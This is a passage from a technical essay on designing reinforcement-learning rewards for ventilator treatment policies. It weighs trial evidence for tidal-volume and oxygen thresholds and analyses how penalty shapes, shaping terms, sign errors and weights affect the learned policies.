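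For oxygen, it is better to penalise the inhaled concentration set on the ventilator, since that is what the lung is exposed to, and to use SpO2 to decide when the penalty applies. For breath size, driving pressure is probably the better measure to penalise in ARDS patients who are not breathing for themselves, if the records contain reliable measurements. At least one ventilator policy from 2026 already earns reward for lowering it. In other cases, the argument for penalising tidal volume is at least as strong.

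### How firm is 10 mL/kg?

The best-known evidence on breath size is the ARDS Network trial, *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000). The investigators randomly assigned patients with ARDS, or a milder form of the same lung injury, to start at either 12 or 6 mL/kg. They stopped the trial after 861 patients because the difference was already clear. In the larger-breath group, 39.8 per cent died before they could go home breathing without help, against 31.0 per cent in the smaller-breath group, or about one fewer death for every 11 patients. The smaller-breath group also averaged 12 days off the ventilator in the first four weeks, against 10 in the larger-breath group.

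This is strong evidence that 12 mL/kg is worse than 6 for patients with ARDS, but much weaker evidence about 10. Breaths in the two groups averaged 11.8 and 6.2 mL/kg over the first three days, and most patients were within 1 mL/kg of their group's average, so few can have received between 8 and 10.

Several very different risk curves would fit the result. If the risk of death rises in a straight line between the two groups, it would be about 37 per cent at 10 mL/kg, 6 points above the low group. If the risk stays flat until 11 and then jumps, 10 is as safe as 6. If it jumps at 7, then 8 and 10 are both as dangerous as 12, yet Lee and colleagues' penalty does not apply at 8. A trial with two groups can show which one did better, but not whether the risk jumps somewhere between them, or where.

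The investigators changed both breath size and the limit on plateau pressure, which is the pressure in the lungs during a short pause after the breath goes in. The limit was 50 cmH2O in one group and 30 in the other, and average plateau pressures were 33 and 25. Some of the benefit may therefore be due to the lower pressure limit. Five years later, *Tidal volume reduction in patients with acute lung injury* (2005) still called it controversial how far doctors should reduce volumes or pressures, and reviewed whether plateau pressure has any safe upper limit.

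Most doctors were using less than 12 mL/kg. *Unshrinking the baby lung to calm the VILI vortex* cites an analysis of 2,587 patients whom the trial investigators had screened but not enrolled, and who received about 10 mL/kg as standard care. A threshold of 10 mL/kg is therefore close to ordinary practice in the 1990s, but neither group in the trial received that dose.

Peine and colleagues reported in 2021 that guidelines suggested starting ARDS patients at a tidal volume of 6 mL/kg and keeping other patients below 8 mL/kg. A penalty that begins around 10 mL/kg does not encode that advice, because a policy could give every patient 9 mL/kg for three days without being penalised. This may be a sensible choice if the designers only want to prevent extremes, but they should say so and not cite the guidelines as the source of the number.

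The right threshold probably also depends on how stiff the lung is. *Management of severe acute respiratory distress syndrome* summarises newer analyses suggesting that smaller breaths save more lives in patients with stiffer lungs. This makes sense if pressure causes the damage. Going from 12 to 6 mL/kg reduces the woman's breath by 360 mL, which lowers her driving pressure by about 7 cmH2O at a compliance of 50 and by about 14 at a compliance of 25.

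Larger breaths might even help some patients. Grieco et al. (2026) divided 1,158 ventilated patients with acute brain injuries into three groups by lung stiffness. Tidal volumes were similar across the groups (medians of 7.9, 7.6 and 7.1 mL/kg), but median driving pressure rose with stiffness, from 5 to 9 to 12 cmH2O. In patients with low stiffness, higher tidal volumes were associated with about half the odds of dying in intensive care (odds ratio 0.52). In those with stiff lungs, there was no clear association. One possible explanation is that larger breaths remove more carbon dioxide, which widens the brain's blood vessels and can raise the pressure inside the skull.

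That finding is hard to reconcile with the 12-hospital study, in which larger breaths were associated with more deaths among patients without ARDS. Doctors chose the tidal volumes in both studies, so unadjusted differences between patients could explain either result. I would not raise a threshold because of the brain-injury study, especially since most of its patients received well below 10 mL/kg. But the study is a good reason not to assume that an ARDS threshold will protect patients when copied into a system for a neurological ward.

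### How firm is an FiO2 of 0.6?

The oxygen threshold has less support from trials, even though researchers have run many more of them. Nearly all compared blood oxygen targets, not FiO2 limits, and most found no difference.

In the HOT-ICU trial of patients with acute respiratory failure, a lower oxygen target did not reduce deaths at 90 days (Healio, *Lower oxygenation target for acute hypoxemic respiratory failure does not reduce mortality*, 2021). PILOT compared three SpO2 targets between 90 and 98 per cent and found no significant difference in the number of days that patients were alive and off the ventilator (Healio, *Similar outcomes found between varying oxygenation targets in mechanical ventilation*, 2022). *Low versus high peripheral oxygen saturation directed oxygen therapy* reports another negative result and describes one more from ICU-ROX, a trial of 1,000 patients. A meta-analysis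 of 13 trials and 10,632 patients, discussed in *Precision Oxygen Therapy in the Intensive Care Unit*, put the relative risk of death at 90 days at 1.01 (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.08).

The UK-ROX trial by Martin and colleagues was larger than those 13 combined. After adjustment, mortality was an estimated 0.7 percentage points higher with less oxygen (confidence interval 0.7 points lower to 2.0 points higher). Giving all patients less oxygen is therefore very unlikely to have a large benefit, at least within the range British doctors use.

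A newer trial, LOGICAL, enrolled 1,840 unconscious patients after cardiac arrest. According to The Bottom Line's *LOGICAL*, a summary for intensive care doctors, staff lowered FiO2 as far as 0.21 in one group as long as SpO2 stayed above 90, and in the other kept it at 0.3 or more with no upper limit on SpO2. The typical patient in the low-oxygen group spent 21 per cent of the time at an SpO2 of 97 or above, against 53 per cent in the other group. Six months later, 38.2 per cent of the low-oxygen group and 39.7 per cent of the other group had survived with a good recovery. In *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Arrest*, from the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand (MRINZ), the co-lead investigator Paul Young concludes that doctors need not avoid a mild excess of oxygen, but that avoiding extreme excess remains reasonable.

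These trials don't show that an FiO2 of 0.6 is safe, or that it is a better threshold than 0.5 or 0.7. Patients in UK-ROX typically received far less, and LOGICAL's FiO2 floor was 0.3. HOT-ICU is more relevant because its patients had failing lungs and needed higher concentrations. But it tested a lower target for blood oxygen, not a cap on FiO2, so it can't show whether harm begins at 0.6. The septic shock trial that was stopped early used an FiO2 of 1.0, so it can't show where harm begins either.

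Time above a threshold may be the wrong quantity to penalise. Martin and colleagues measured exposure as a dose, multiplying the inspired oxygen fraction in excess of room air's by the hours of exposure. A full day at 0.54 is then about the same dose as ten hours on pure oxygen, but a penalty that starts at 0.55 would apply only to the pure oxygen. Researchers don't know whether dose or time above a threshold tracks lung damage better.

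The limit for low blood oxygen is firmer, although it doesn't come from trials either. Skrifvars and Aneman (2025), in *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study*, give the usual definition of low blood oxygen as an SpO2 below 90%. Around that point the curve relating saturation to oxygen pressure steepens, so a small further fall in pressure greatly reduces the oxygen in the blood. No randomised trial has shown that extra oxygen helps these patients, but doctors almost always give it because severe shortage is plainly dangerous. When the two limits conflict, the SpO2 limit should take priority over the uncertain one at 0.6.

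The best oxygen level may also vary with the diagnosis. In a trial of 726 patients with severe COVID-19, described in *Heterogeneity of treatment effect*, patients given a lower oxygen target had more days alive without life support. Thomas (2026), in *Critical Care Trials 2026*, reports a small benefit for ventilated children at a lower SpO2 of 88 to 92%.

The evidence for other groups is still changing. *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)*, a 2026 meta-analysis, advises caution about low targets in ARDS and reports possible benefit from them in sepsis and after cardiac arrest. LOGICAL did not confirm the benefit after cardiac arrest. For sepsis, Martin and colleagues cite a machine-learning analysis that instead favours more oxygen, though their own trial found no significant difference between diagnoses.

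Mega-ROX, a much larger trial, may settle some of this. It has enrolled 40,000 patients in 137 intensive care units across 14 countries, according to MRINZ. The investigators expect the effect of oxygen to differ between groups of patients, so they have built separate trials into the larger one, according to the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society (ANZICS). OXY-BREATHES still lists Mega-ROX as ongoing. But Mega-ROX's liberal group has a minimum FiO2 of only 0.3, so designers may learn more from the trial about which patients need different oxygen targets than about the FiO2 at which harm begins.

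### Choosing a threshold and writing it down

Since the evidence does not establish a number, designers have to choose one and document the choice so that others can challenge it. A workable procedure has seven steps.

1. Name the injury that the penalty should prevent and the patients it should protect. "Overstretching in adults with ARDS who are not breathing for themselves" is specific enough to check. "Unsafe ventilation" is not.
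2. Pick the quantity closest to that injury that the records contain reliably. If driving pressure is missing for half the patients, use tidal volume and note what that loses.
3. Write down the doses that the trials compared, and whether the threshold falls between them. For 10 mL/kg the entry would read: 6 against 12, in ARDS only, with different pressure limits.
4. Count how often clinicians crossed the threshold, both before and after cleaning the data. In Peine and colleagues' test set, clinicians used an FiO2 above 0.55 in about 6 per cent of decisions. Lee and colleagues' imitation of clinicians from the same database did so in about a quarter of steps. The two studies prepared their data differently, and Peine and colleagues removed statistical outliers, which could include patients on very high oxygen. Those are the patients who matter most here.
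5. Ask intensive care doctors to describe patients who should be above the threshold, and keep those cases for testing the finished policy.
6. Train the policy again with the threshold moved in each direction, for example to 8 mL/kg or to an FiO2 of 0.5 and 0.7. If the recommendations change a lot, report that next to the main result.
7. Record who chose the number, on what date, and which new findings would reopen the decision. For oxygen, the results of Mega-ROX belong on that list.

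## The shape of the penalty and the behaviour each shape teaches

After choosing a quantity and a threshold, designers must decide how the penalty changes as a setting moves past the threshold. Two rewards can share a threshold of 10 mL/kg and give the same penalty for a breath of 14 mL/kg, yet produce different policies, because the learned policy depends on the differences in penalty between the available settings.

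The table compares six penalty shapes for tidal volume x, in mL/kg. The excess e is x − 10 above the threshold of 10 mL/kg and zero below it. The weights are made up, and chosen so that a breath of 14 mL/kg gets a one-point penalty under every shape.

| Shape | Cost of one step | 9.9 mL/kg | 10 mL/kg | 12 mL/kg | 14 mL/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 1 if x is 10 or more | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
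| Ramp | e ÷ 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Square | e² ÷ 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Size of the setting (range 4 to 14) | (x − 4) ÷ 10 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Sudden change (last breath was 8) | distance from last breath ÷ 6 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Time above the line (third step in a row) | steps in a row ÷ 3, if x is 10 or more | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Steps, ramps and squares

The fixed step applies no penalty below 10 mL/kg and the same penalty at every volume from 10 up. A breath of 9.9 mL/kg is not penalised, while breaths of 10 and 14 are penalised equally. The policy's sensible choices are therefore a setting just below 10 or whichever higher setting would be best without the penalty. If a patient on 14 mL/kg could manage on 11, lowering the volume to 11 would not reduce the penalty.

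A step penalty on a measurement has the same flaw. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) trains treatment policies for sepsis and ventilation. Its ventilation reward adds a fixed amount when SpO2 is between 94 and 98 per cent and subtracts half that amount otherwise. Raising SpO2 from 93 to 94 therefore increases the reward by one and a half times the fixed amount, while raising it from 70 to 93 leaves the reward unchanged. The woman with pneumonia, at 84 per cent, receives the same penalty on this term as a patient at 99.

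A ramp penalty is zero up to the threshold and then rises steadily, so each mL/kg cut from the excess lowers the penalty by the same amount. A squared penalty rises slowly just above the threshold and faster further from it. Going from 14 to 12 mL/kg lowers the squared penalty by 0.75 points and the ramp penalty by 0.5, but going from 11 to 10 lowers the squared penalty by only 0.06, compared with 0.25 for the ramp. The squared penalty therefore strongly discourages extreme settings but barely discourages small excesses.

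Suppose that larger breaths help a patient by a constant 0.1 points per mL/kg, up to a maximum of 14 mL/kg. The policy then stays just below 10 under the step penalty and at 10 under the ramp. Under the square, it settles at 10.8, where the added penalty for slightly more volume equals the added benefit. If the benefit is 0.3 points per mL/kg, the policy goes to 14 under both the step and the ramp, but only to 12.4 under the square. In practice, each further increase in dose usually brings less benefit. The ramp can then also lead to a setting between 10 and 14, but under the step, lowering a setting that remains above 10 still doesn't reduce the penalty.

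Ward, Asmar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Control of Mechanical Ventilators with Learned Respiratory Dynamics*, used ramps for seven health measurements. Their controllers treated 100 simulated ARDS patients for 48 hours, choosing settings every half hour. Several simulated many possible sequences of settings two hours ahead and compared their rewards. A plateau pressure up to 30 cmH2O scores 1 point, and the score falls by 4 points for each unit above that, so a pressure of 35 scores −19. An SpO2 between 88% and 95% scores half a point, and the score falls by a quarter point for each percentage point outside that range. One unit of excess pressure therefore lowers the reward as much as a 16-percentage-point deviation in SpO2 does through the SpO2 score, although a separate term also penalises low oxygen pressure in the blood. The ramp makes such trade-offs easy to calculate, so a doctor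 can judge whether they are reasonable.

Squared penalties are sensitive to data errors. If someone mistypes a breath as 100 mL/kg, the squared penalty in the table is 506 points, which could outweigh thousands of ordinary steps. The penalty for FiO2 cannot grow this way because FiO2 has a maximum of 1.0.

A bell-curve reward behaves like a squared penalty near its target but flattens far away. In *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026), the reward written by a language model uses a bell curve for blood pH that peaks at 7.4. A pH of 7.35 scores 0.61 and 7.3 scores 0.14, but 7.2 and 7.0 both score practically zero. Treatment that raises a patient's pH from 7.0 to 7.2 therefore earns almost nothing on this term, although the patient is in great danger.

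### A cost on the size of every setting

Some designers drop the threshold and charge for treatment itself. Ward and colleagues add this cost to their health terms:

cost = Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − lowᵢ) / (highᵢ − lowᵢ)

Here aᵢ is one of six ventilator settings, lowᵢ and highᵢ are the ends of its sensible range, and wᵢ is its weight. The settings are FiO2, inspiratory pressure, the length of each inhalation, breathing rate, PEEP, and how fast the pressure rises. The paper does not give the weights. The penalty for each setting rises in a straight line from the bottom of its range, so if the patient's measurements stay the same, the policy always earns more reward by lowering the setting.

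A penalty on the size of a setting suits oxygen fairly well, since a patient with an SpO2 of 97% on an FiO2 of 0.5 could often do with less. It suits PEEP badly, because PEEP can protect the lung. For tidal volume, the penalty still favours smaller breaths below 6 mL/kg, where the lung may need no further protection and carbon dioxide can build up. It would strengthen VentAI's odd tendency towards breaths of 2.5 to 5 mL/kg.

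Ward and colleagues tested their reward on a deliberately aggressive policy that used pure oxygen, a PEEP of 18 to 24 and the largest tidal volume the ARDSnet protocol allows. The policy scored poorly, which they take as validation. But the low score may have come from the health terms rather than the action penalty, because blood pH was in the healthy range only 15 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent under the ARDSnet protocol, and the health terms also penalise too much oxygen in the blood. A better test would compare policies trained with and without the action penalty.

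Ward and colleagues also found that a controller that planned with the full simulator earned slightly more reward than the ARDSnet protocol, but the protocol did as well or slightly better on most health measurements. They acknowledge that the reward and the clinical goals may be misaligned.

### Costs that depend on earlier steps

A penalty on sudden changes is V-shaped, with its minimum at the previous setting, so its effect depends on where the patient starts. In the table, the last breath was 8 mL/kg. If it had been 14, staying at 14 would incur no penalty, while coming down to 10 would incur a penalty of 0.67. The penalty would then discourage correcting a dangerous setting. It would also discourage an emergency increase in oxygen as much as a needless one.

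A V-shaped penalty doesn't favour gradual changes over sudden ones. Raising tidal volume from 6 to 10 mL/kg in one jump incurs the same total penalty as raising it in four steps of 1 mL/kg. If the penalty is the square of each change, the jump incurs 16 units and the four steps incur 4 in total. Designers who want to discourage only escalation can penalise only increases, and they can exempt oxygen when SpO2 is low.

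A penalty that grows with time above the threshold suits injuries that build up, such as those from long exposure to oxygen. If the first four-hour step above the threshold adds 1 unit, the second adds 2, and so on, 18 steps in a row add 171 units. The policy can then exceed the threshold briefly for a small penalty, but the incentive to lower the setting grows with each step.

If the count restarts whenever the setting drops below the threshold, the policy can reduce its penalty by dropping below it briefly. Repeating two steps above the threshold and one below for 72 hours incurs a penalty of only 18 units, yet the patient still spends two thirds of the time above the threshold and has six interruptions. A running total that either never resets or fades slowly prevents this.

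Both kinds of penalty require the state to include some history. If the state omits the previous setting or the time already spent above the threshold, two patients whose states are identical can receive different penalties for the same action, and the Q-value averages them.

*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) describes AIVE, a system that helps patients breathe as they wake from general anaesthesia. Every second it chooses whether to ventilate, by machine or by hand. The researchers trained and tuned it on 12,160 operations at a hospital in Seoul and kept another 2,146 for testing. One penalty counts accumulated time without breathing beyond six seconds, and the state correctly includes this running total. Four more penalties cover SpO2 below 97 per cent and rises of 20 per cent or more in heart rate, blood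 pressure and peak airway pressure. Anaesthesia experts set the weights.

The reward for each second is the negative of this total, but never lower than −20. This cap keeps a few extreme readings from dominating training. But once the reward reaches −20, neither further deterioration nor slight improvement in the patient changes it. If the breathing term adds one point for each second without a breath beyond six, a 26-second pause reaches the cap by itself, and a falling SpO2 then has no effect on the reward.

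The cap probably affects many patients, because the designers set it at what they call the first quantile of the rewards. If they mean the lowest quarter, about a quarter of the recorded seconds were at the cap. AIVE had a higher estimated reward than the clinicians, but that comparison uses the same capped reward, so it can't show whether the policy neglects patients at their worst moments. A much lower cap, or a gentler slope in place of a flat floor, would keep some incentive to help those patients.

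### Why a penalty on the action changes the best policy

Designers often add rewards to make learning faster and hope that the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as a score for how healthy the patient is. For a move from state s to state s′, add

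F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is *potential-based shaping*, and it never changes which policies are best.

A short proof appears in lecture slides by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Adding F changes every Q-value from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so the actions keep their order. (Without discounting, the final state must have a potential of zero.)

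The slides also describe a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 at its goal. If the designers add 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses only 1, so the bicycle can collect points forever by going round in circles. With a potential, the move back also loses the 3 added points, so the extra rewards cancel. When there is no discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero around any loop of states (Brown University, 2024).

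Lee, Mahendra and Aswani's ventilator reward breaks that rule, because it can reward a recovery in SpO2 without having penalised the fall before it.

A penalty on the action generally breaks it too. If the woman with pneumonia would have the same readings in four hours on an FiO2 of 0.5 or 0.7, potential-based shaping must adjust the reward by the same amount for both choices, because the states before and after are the same. A penalty on high FiO2 adjusts it by different amounts. If the state recorded the oxygen setting, the designers could build a potential-based version, but it would subtract reward when the oxygen was turned up and add it back when the oxygen was turned down, leaving no net penalty for high oxygen over a full cycle.

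The penalty can therefore change the best policy, which is why designers add it, but it will not always do so. If high oxygen leads by 5 points, for example, a penalty of 0.75 leaves it ahead. Ng and colleagues proved only that no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the problem, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described the full set of changes that do preserve the best policies. For clinical work, it is useful to distinguish shaping that only helps a policy learn from a penalty that expresses a medical preference, because doctors need to agree with that preference.

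### A health potential with an action cost

The system in MEDR, called medR, combines the two. Its reward is

r = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a)

where C(a) is the cost of the treatment and λ is its weight. For ventilation, the potential is a health score from 0 to 1 based on seven measurements, including SpO2, blood pH and blood pressure. It gives less credit to old measurements and halves every 48 hours, to discourage long stays. The reward has no term for survival, although the researchers used data on deaths to help pick the measurements and to choose among 20 candidate reward functions.

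Designers normally add potential-based shaping to a reward that defines the goal, but here there is no such reward. Over an endless stay, the potential terms add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state, whatever the policy does. The policy could then improve only the action cost, so the best policy would be to treat as little as possible. Xu and colleagues present the reward as equivalent to maximising health under a limit on treatment, but their proof uses an endless sum, in which the health part is the same for every policy.

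Because real stays end, the discounted potential of the last state remains in the total. Final health therefore counts, but only once, while the action penalty applies every hour.

The sample ventilation code in the appendix shows how uneven this can be. It sets the penalty at half the average level of the three settings, with each level divided by 3. PEEP has two levels, and FiO2 and tidal volume have three each. If the lowest level counts as zero, the policy loses about 0.17 points per hour for giving the woman with pneumonia an FiO2 of 0.7 and a PEEP of 12, even with a gentle breath of 6 mL/kg. After six hours it has lost 0.98 points, while her ending in perfect health would earn it at most 0.86. After 24 hours, the shortest time on a ventilator in the study, it has lost 3.6 and could earn at most 0.56. By this reward alone, the policy should give her the lowest settings.

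The levels also reintroduce the fixed-step penalty. An FiO2 of 0.5 receives the same penalty as pure oxygen, and a breath of 8 mL/kg receives the same penalty as one of 14 mL/kg. A high PEEP adds to the penalty even when it prevents injury.

The trained policies matched the clinicians' oxygen level in about 57 per cent of survivors' steps, more than any competing reward in the study achieved, so they did not simply withdraw support. The learning method probably helped, because it keeps the policy close to what clinicians did. The reward used in training may also differ from the printed sample. Xu and colleagues do report lower doses than under hand-written rewards, as expected. They see this as a way to stop a policy from hiding a patient's decline behind intense treatment. The aim is reasonable, but the arithmetic suggests that the health score needs far more weight, or the hourly penalty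 far less.

### Checking signs and units

Designers can catch some serious errors by calculating the reward for a patient who clearly improves and one who clearly gets worse. The reward formula in Kondrup and colleagues' DeepVent paper fails this test because it rewards a rising severity score, though the code may well have the right sign.

*Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, an appendix to a 2024 ventilation study, has a similar problem. It uses the PF ratio, which is the oxygen pressure in the blood divided by FiO2 and is higher when the lungs work better. As printed, a patient who improves from 200 to 280 loses a point and one who falls from 280 to 200 gains one, even though a ratio above 300 earns 3 points. The signs also look reversed for dead space, the part of each breath that removes no carbon dioxide. At low values, a rise of over 20 per cent earns a point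 and a similar fall loses one. Both rules would be correct if the code calculates change as the old value minus the new one, but the appendix does not specify this.

Readers sometimes cannot run the check. The sepsis reward in medDreamer multiplies rises in organ failure and lactate by constants that need to be negative, but the formula does not show their signs.

A reward term can have the right sign over one part of a variable's range and the wrong sign over another. The medR ventilation code always scores lower carbon dioxide as better, although its own comments give a normal range of 35 to 45 mmHg. A normal level of 40 scores 0.52, while 25, well below normal, scores 0.79. This rewards ventilating the patient too hard, which a penalty on large breaths should prevent.

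Units can distort a penalty just as badly. The reward that Ward and colleagues print deducts 4 points for a heart rate one beat per minute above the healthy range, but only 0.3 for a fall in blood pH from 7.3 to a life-threatening 7.0. This is because it deducts 1 point per whole unit of pH, and patients rarely move even half a unit. Units also matter when the penalty squares an excess in FiO2. An excess of 0.4 gives 0.16, but the same excess written as 40 per cent gives 1,600, so a weight chosen for one scale is wrong by a factor of 10,000 on the other.

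The trained systems may not have contained these errors, because published formulas and code can differ from what the researchers ran. The medR ventilation sample, for example, calls a function it never defines, so it would stop with an error if run as printed. The check therefore has to run the code that produces the training rewards on a few invented patients whose correct scores a doctor has worked out beforehand.

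## Setting the size of the penalty

If a penalty's weight is too large, the learned policy can withhold oxygen from patients who need it, even when the penalty has the right sign, units and shape. Lee, Mahendra and Aswani tuned their weights to 0.375 for tidal volume and 0.75 for oxygen. How strict 0.75 is depends on the other terms in the reward and on how long the patient needs the penalized setting.

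### The break-even weight

Compare two plans for the same patient, one with the high setting and one with a milder setting. Let G be the extra reward the high setting brings before any penalty, N the number of extra steps it spends above the threshold, and λ the penalty weight. The high setting has the better total when

G > λN, or equivalently λ < G / N

The break-even weight is G / N. Both G and N are averages over what might happen to the patient, and a discount factor makes later steps count less in each.

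A hypothetical man has an SpO2 of 88. Over the next four hours, it would rise to 89 on an FiO2 of 0.5 or to 92 on 0.7, but it would stay at 92 only while the oxygen stayed high. The reward, like Lee and colleagues', counts changes in SpO2, so the higher setting earns 4 points and the lower one earns 1. G, the difference, is 3.

If the record covers a single step, the break-even weight is 3, and a weight of 0.75 leaves the high setting well ahead. But suppose he needs the oxygen for 72 hours, or 18 steps. As with the woman with pneumonia earlier, the rise counts only once, so G is still 3, while the penalties add up to 13.5 (12.4 with a discount factor of 0.99). Four steps of penalties cancel the gain, so with this weight the high setting scores worse for any similar patient who needs it for more than 16 hours, even though it scores better over a single step.

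The last column of the table uses a different reward, which gives 1 point for every step with SpO2 in a target range that includes 92 but not 89. The figures are undiscounted.

| Time he needs high oxygen | Steps | Break-even weight if the reward counts changes | Break-even weight if the reward counts steps in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 24 hours | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
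| 48 hours | 12 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 72 hours | 18 | 0.17 | 1 |

Lee and colleagues tried five weights for each penalty: 0.1875, 0.375, 0.75, 1.5 and 3. Even with the smallest weight, the policy would not give this man oxygen for the full 72 hours. At 0.75, the extra gain would have to exceed 12.4 points, and their reward does not count any change that reaches 95 or above, so only a patient who would otherwise stay below about 82.6 could qualify.

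The calculation also makes the reward look better than it is, because it assumes that the record ends while the high oxygen is still making a difference. Suppose his lungs heal on the third day and he reaches 92 on an FiO2 of 0.5 under either plan. The total change in SpO2 is 4 points both ways. High oxygen would have spared him two days of low saturation, but it earns almost nothing extra, so even a small penalty makes it the lower-scoring plan. If the record always ended at 72 hours, the best-scoring plan would be to leave him at 89 for 68 hours, then turn the oxygen up at the last review and incur one penalty. Lee and colleagues' policies could not time this deliberately, because the patient features they receive do not include elapsed time.

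The break-even rule does not fully describe what their neural network learned. With the weight at 0.75, the network still used high oxygen in 11.75 per cent of steps, although only 13 per cent of patients started at an SpO2 of 95 or below and could benefit from it immediately. One likely reason is conservative Q-learning, which raises the Q-values of settings that clinicians often chose and so offsets part of the penalty. The network also can't determine how long a patient will need oxygen, so it averages over recorded patients with short and long needs. Some of its Q-values are also wrong. The rule is therefore more useful for checking the reward than for predicting the trained policy.

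### Why a weight cannot be copied from another study

The discount factor affects how strict a penalty weight is. At 0.75, the value Kondrup and colleagues chose, an endless series of equal penalties adds up to only four times the first one. A penalty weight of 0.75 could then never lower the man's total by more than 3 points, so he would keep his oxygen however long he needed it. The same discounting would also make any later harm count for less.

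How strict a penalty is also depends on the step length. If the system made a decision every ten minutes, 72 hours would contain 432 steps, and the man's penalties would total 324 points for the same 3-point gain. Keeping the penalty equally strict would mean dividing the weight by 24, to about 0.03. For the same reasons, the 30-point penalty in the sepsis work described in the next section is not 40 times as strict as one of 0.75.

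### Counting the level instead of the change

With 1 point for each step in range, the number of steps cancels out. Each step on high oxygen scores 1 − λ more than a step at 89, so any λ below 1 permits the high setting for as long as the man needs it. Once he can stay in range on an FiO2 of 0.5, the high setting earns nothing extra and still incurs the penalty, so the policy should turn the oxygen down, as the designers want.

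The weight also becomes easier to discuss with a doctor. If high oxygen might not work, its expected gain is the increase in the probability that saturation is in range. A weight of 0.75 means using high oxygen only if it raises that probability by more than 75 percentage points, which most doctors would presumably find far too strict. With a weight of 0.2, the threshold is 20 points.

Scoring changes can still be useful. The appendix *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model* scores relative changes in oxygenation and dead space because patients vary so much that a fixed target may not suit them. A patient with permanently damaged lungs might never reach the range, so a range reward would give no credit for bringing him from 75 to 86. Kondrup and colleagues also score changes in their small step reward, to encourage continuous improvement and give the program more frequent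 feedback than survival alone.

But a designer can adapt a level-based reward to these patients without going back to rewarding changes. The range can depend on the patient, and the score can fall gradually as the value drops below it, so that 86 earns more than 75 at every step. Change-based rewards are reasonable for speeding up learning, but they don't offset a recurring penalty well.

If a level reward gives a point for every hour in range, a policy can collect more points by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator longer than necessary.

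### IntelliLung: balancing range, time and survival

The IntelliLung project, mentioned earlier, built its reward around this problem. The team posted the work in 2025 and published it in 2026 as *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues). They trained on 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation from three databases, with one decision per hour. The reward for each step is a sum of three terms:

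r = range term + time term + ventilator-free-day term

The range term scores whether seven measurements, including SpO2, blood pH, blood pressure and heart rate, are within safe limits. Doctors from several hospitals agreed on the measurements and their weights. The time term subtracts 1 point per step, so a longer stay on the ventilator does not increase the total reward merely because the measurements are good.

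The third term is based on ventilator-free days, a common outcome in intensive care trials that reflects early recovery as well as survival. A patient who dies scores zero, and a survivor scores the number of days between coming off the ventilator and either going back on it or reaching day 30.

This third reward was hard to weight if given only at the end of the stay. Too large a weight made the hourly range term irrelevant, and too small a weight gave early decisions no credit unless the discount factor was close to 1, which makes Q-values less reliable when data are sparse. Yousuf and colleagues therefore gave the reward at every step. That would normally encourage long stays, but ventilator-free days shrink towards zero as time on the ventilator grows.

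To test the balance, they measured whether stays with higher Q-values also had better range scores. The 2025 preprint gives these correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and 0 would be none:

| Reward used in training | Correlation with range score | Correlation with length of ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days at each step, plus safe ranges | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Survival only (±100 at the end) | −0.04 | −0.31 |
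| Survival (±100 at the end), plus safe ranges | 0.04 | −0.33 |

Adding the range term to the survival reward made almost no difference. The term was in the formula, but the Q-values hardly reflected it.

The break-even rule helps explain why. Death scores −100 and survival +100, a difference of 200 points, so a step penalty of 0.75 equals a 0.375-percentage-point change in the chance of survival. If random error in the Q-values makes high oxygen look half a percentage point better for survival, the penalty has no effect on the choice. Errors of that size are unavoidable, since even Martin and colleagues' large randomised trial estimated the effect of oxygen on deaths only to within a range of 2.7 percentage points. Designers who want both a survival reward and a penalty therefore have to scale them together.

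The correlation of 0.37 shows only that the Q-values reflect the range term, not that IntelliLung's policy would help patients. This is a modest but worthwhile check. Researchers could test a penalty the same way, by correlating the Q-values with time above the threshold, once with the penalty in the reward and once without. In the published version, Yousuf and colleagues chose among rewards by optimising for several goals at once, which they report treated the clinical goals more evenly.

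### Grid search and trial and error

The most common way to find a weight is to train with several and keep the best. Lee and colleagues searched 125 combinations of their five values for each penalty and five strengths of conservative Q-learning. On the validation data, the selected network raised SpO2 by an average of 0.070 points.

Before a grid search can select a weight, someone must decide how to balance higher SpO2 against less time at aggressive settings, such as how many points of SpO2 justify a given amount of time on high oxygen. The weight was supposed to set that trade-off, and Lee and colleagues do not state the rule they used. The 0.070 is also an average over all patients, so it would barely fall if the weight led the policy to deny oxygen to the few who need it.

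Clinical cases can narrow the grid of penalty weights before any training. Suppose the reward is 1 point for each step with adequate saturation, and doctors would accept high oxygen if it raised a patient's chance of adequate saturation by 30 percentage points, but not if it raised that chance by only 10. The weight must then lie between 0.1 and 0.3. The search can compare weights in that interval, scoring each on patients who start with low saturation as well as on the whole group.

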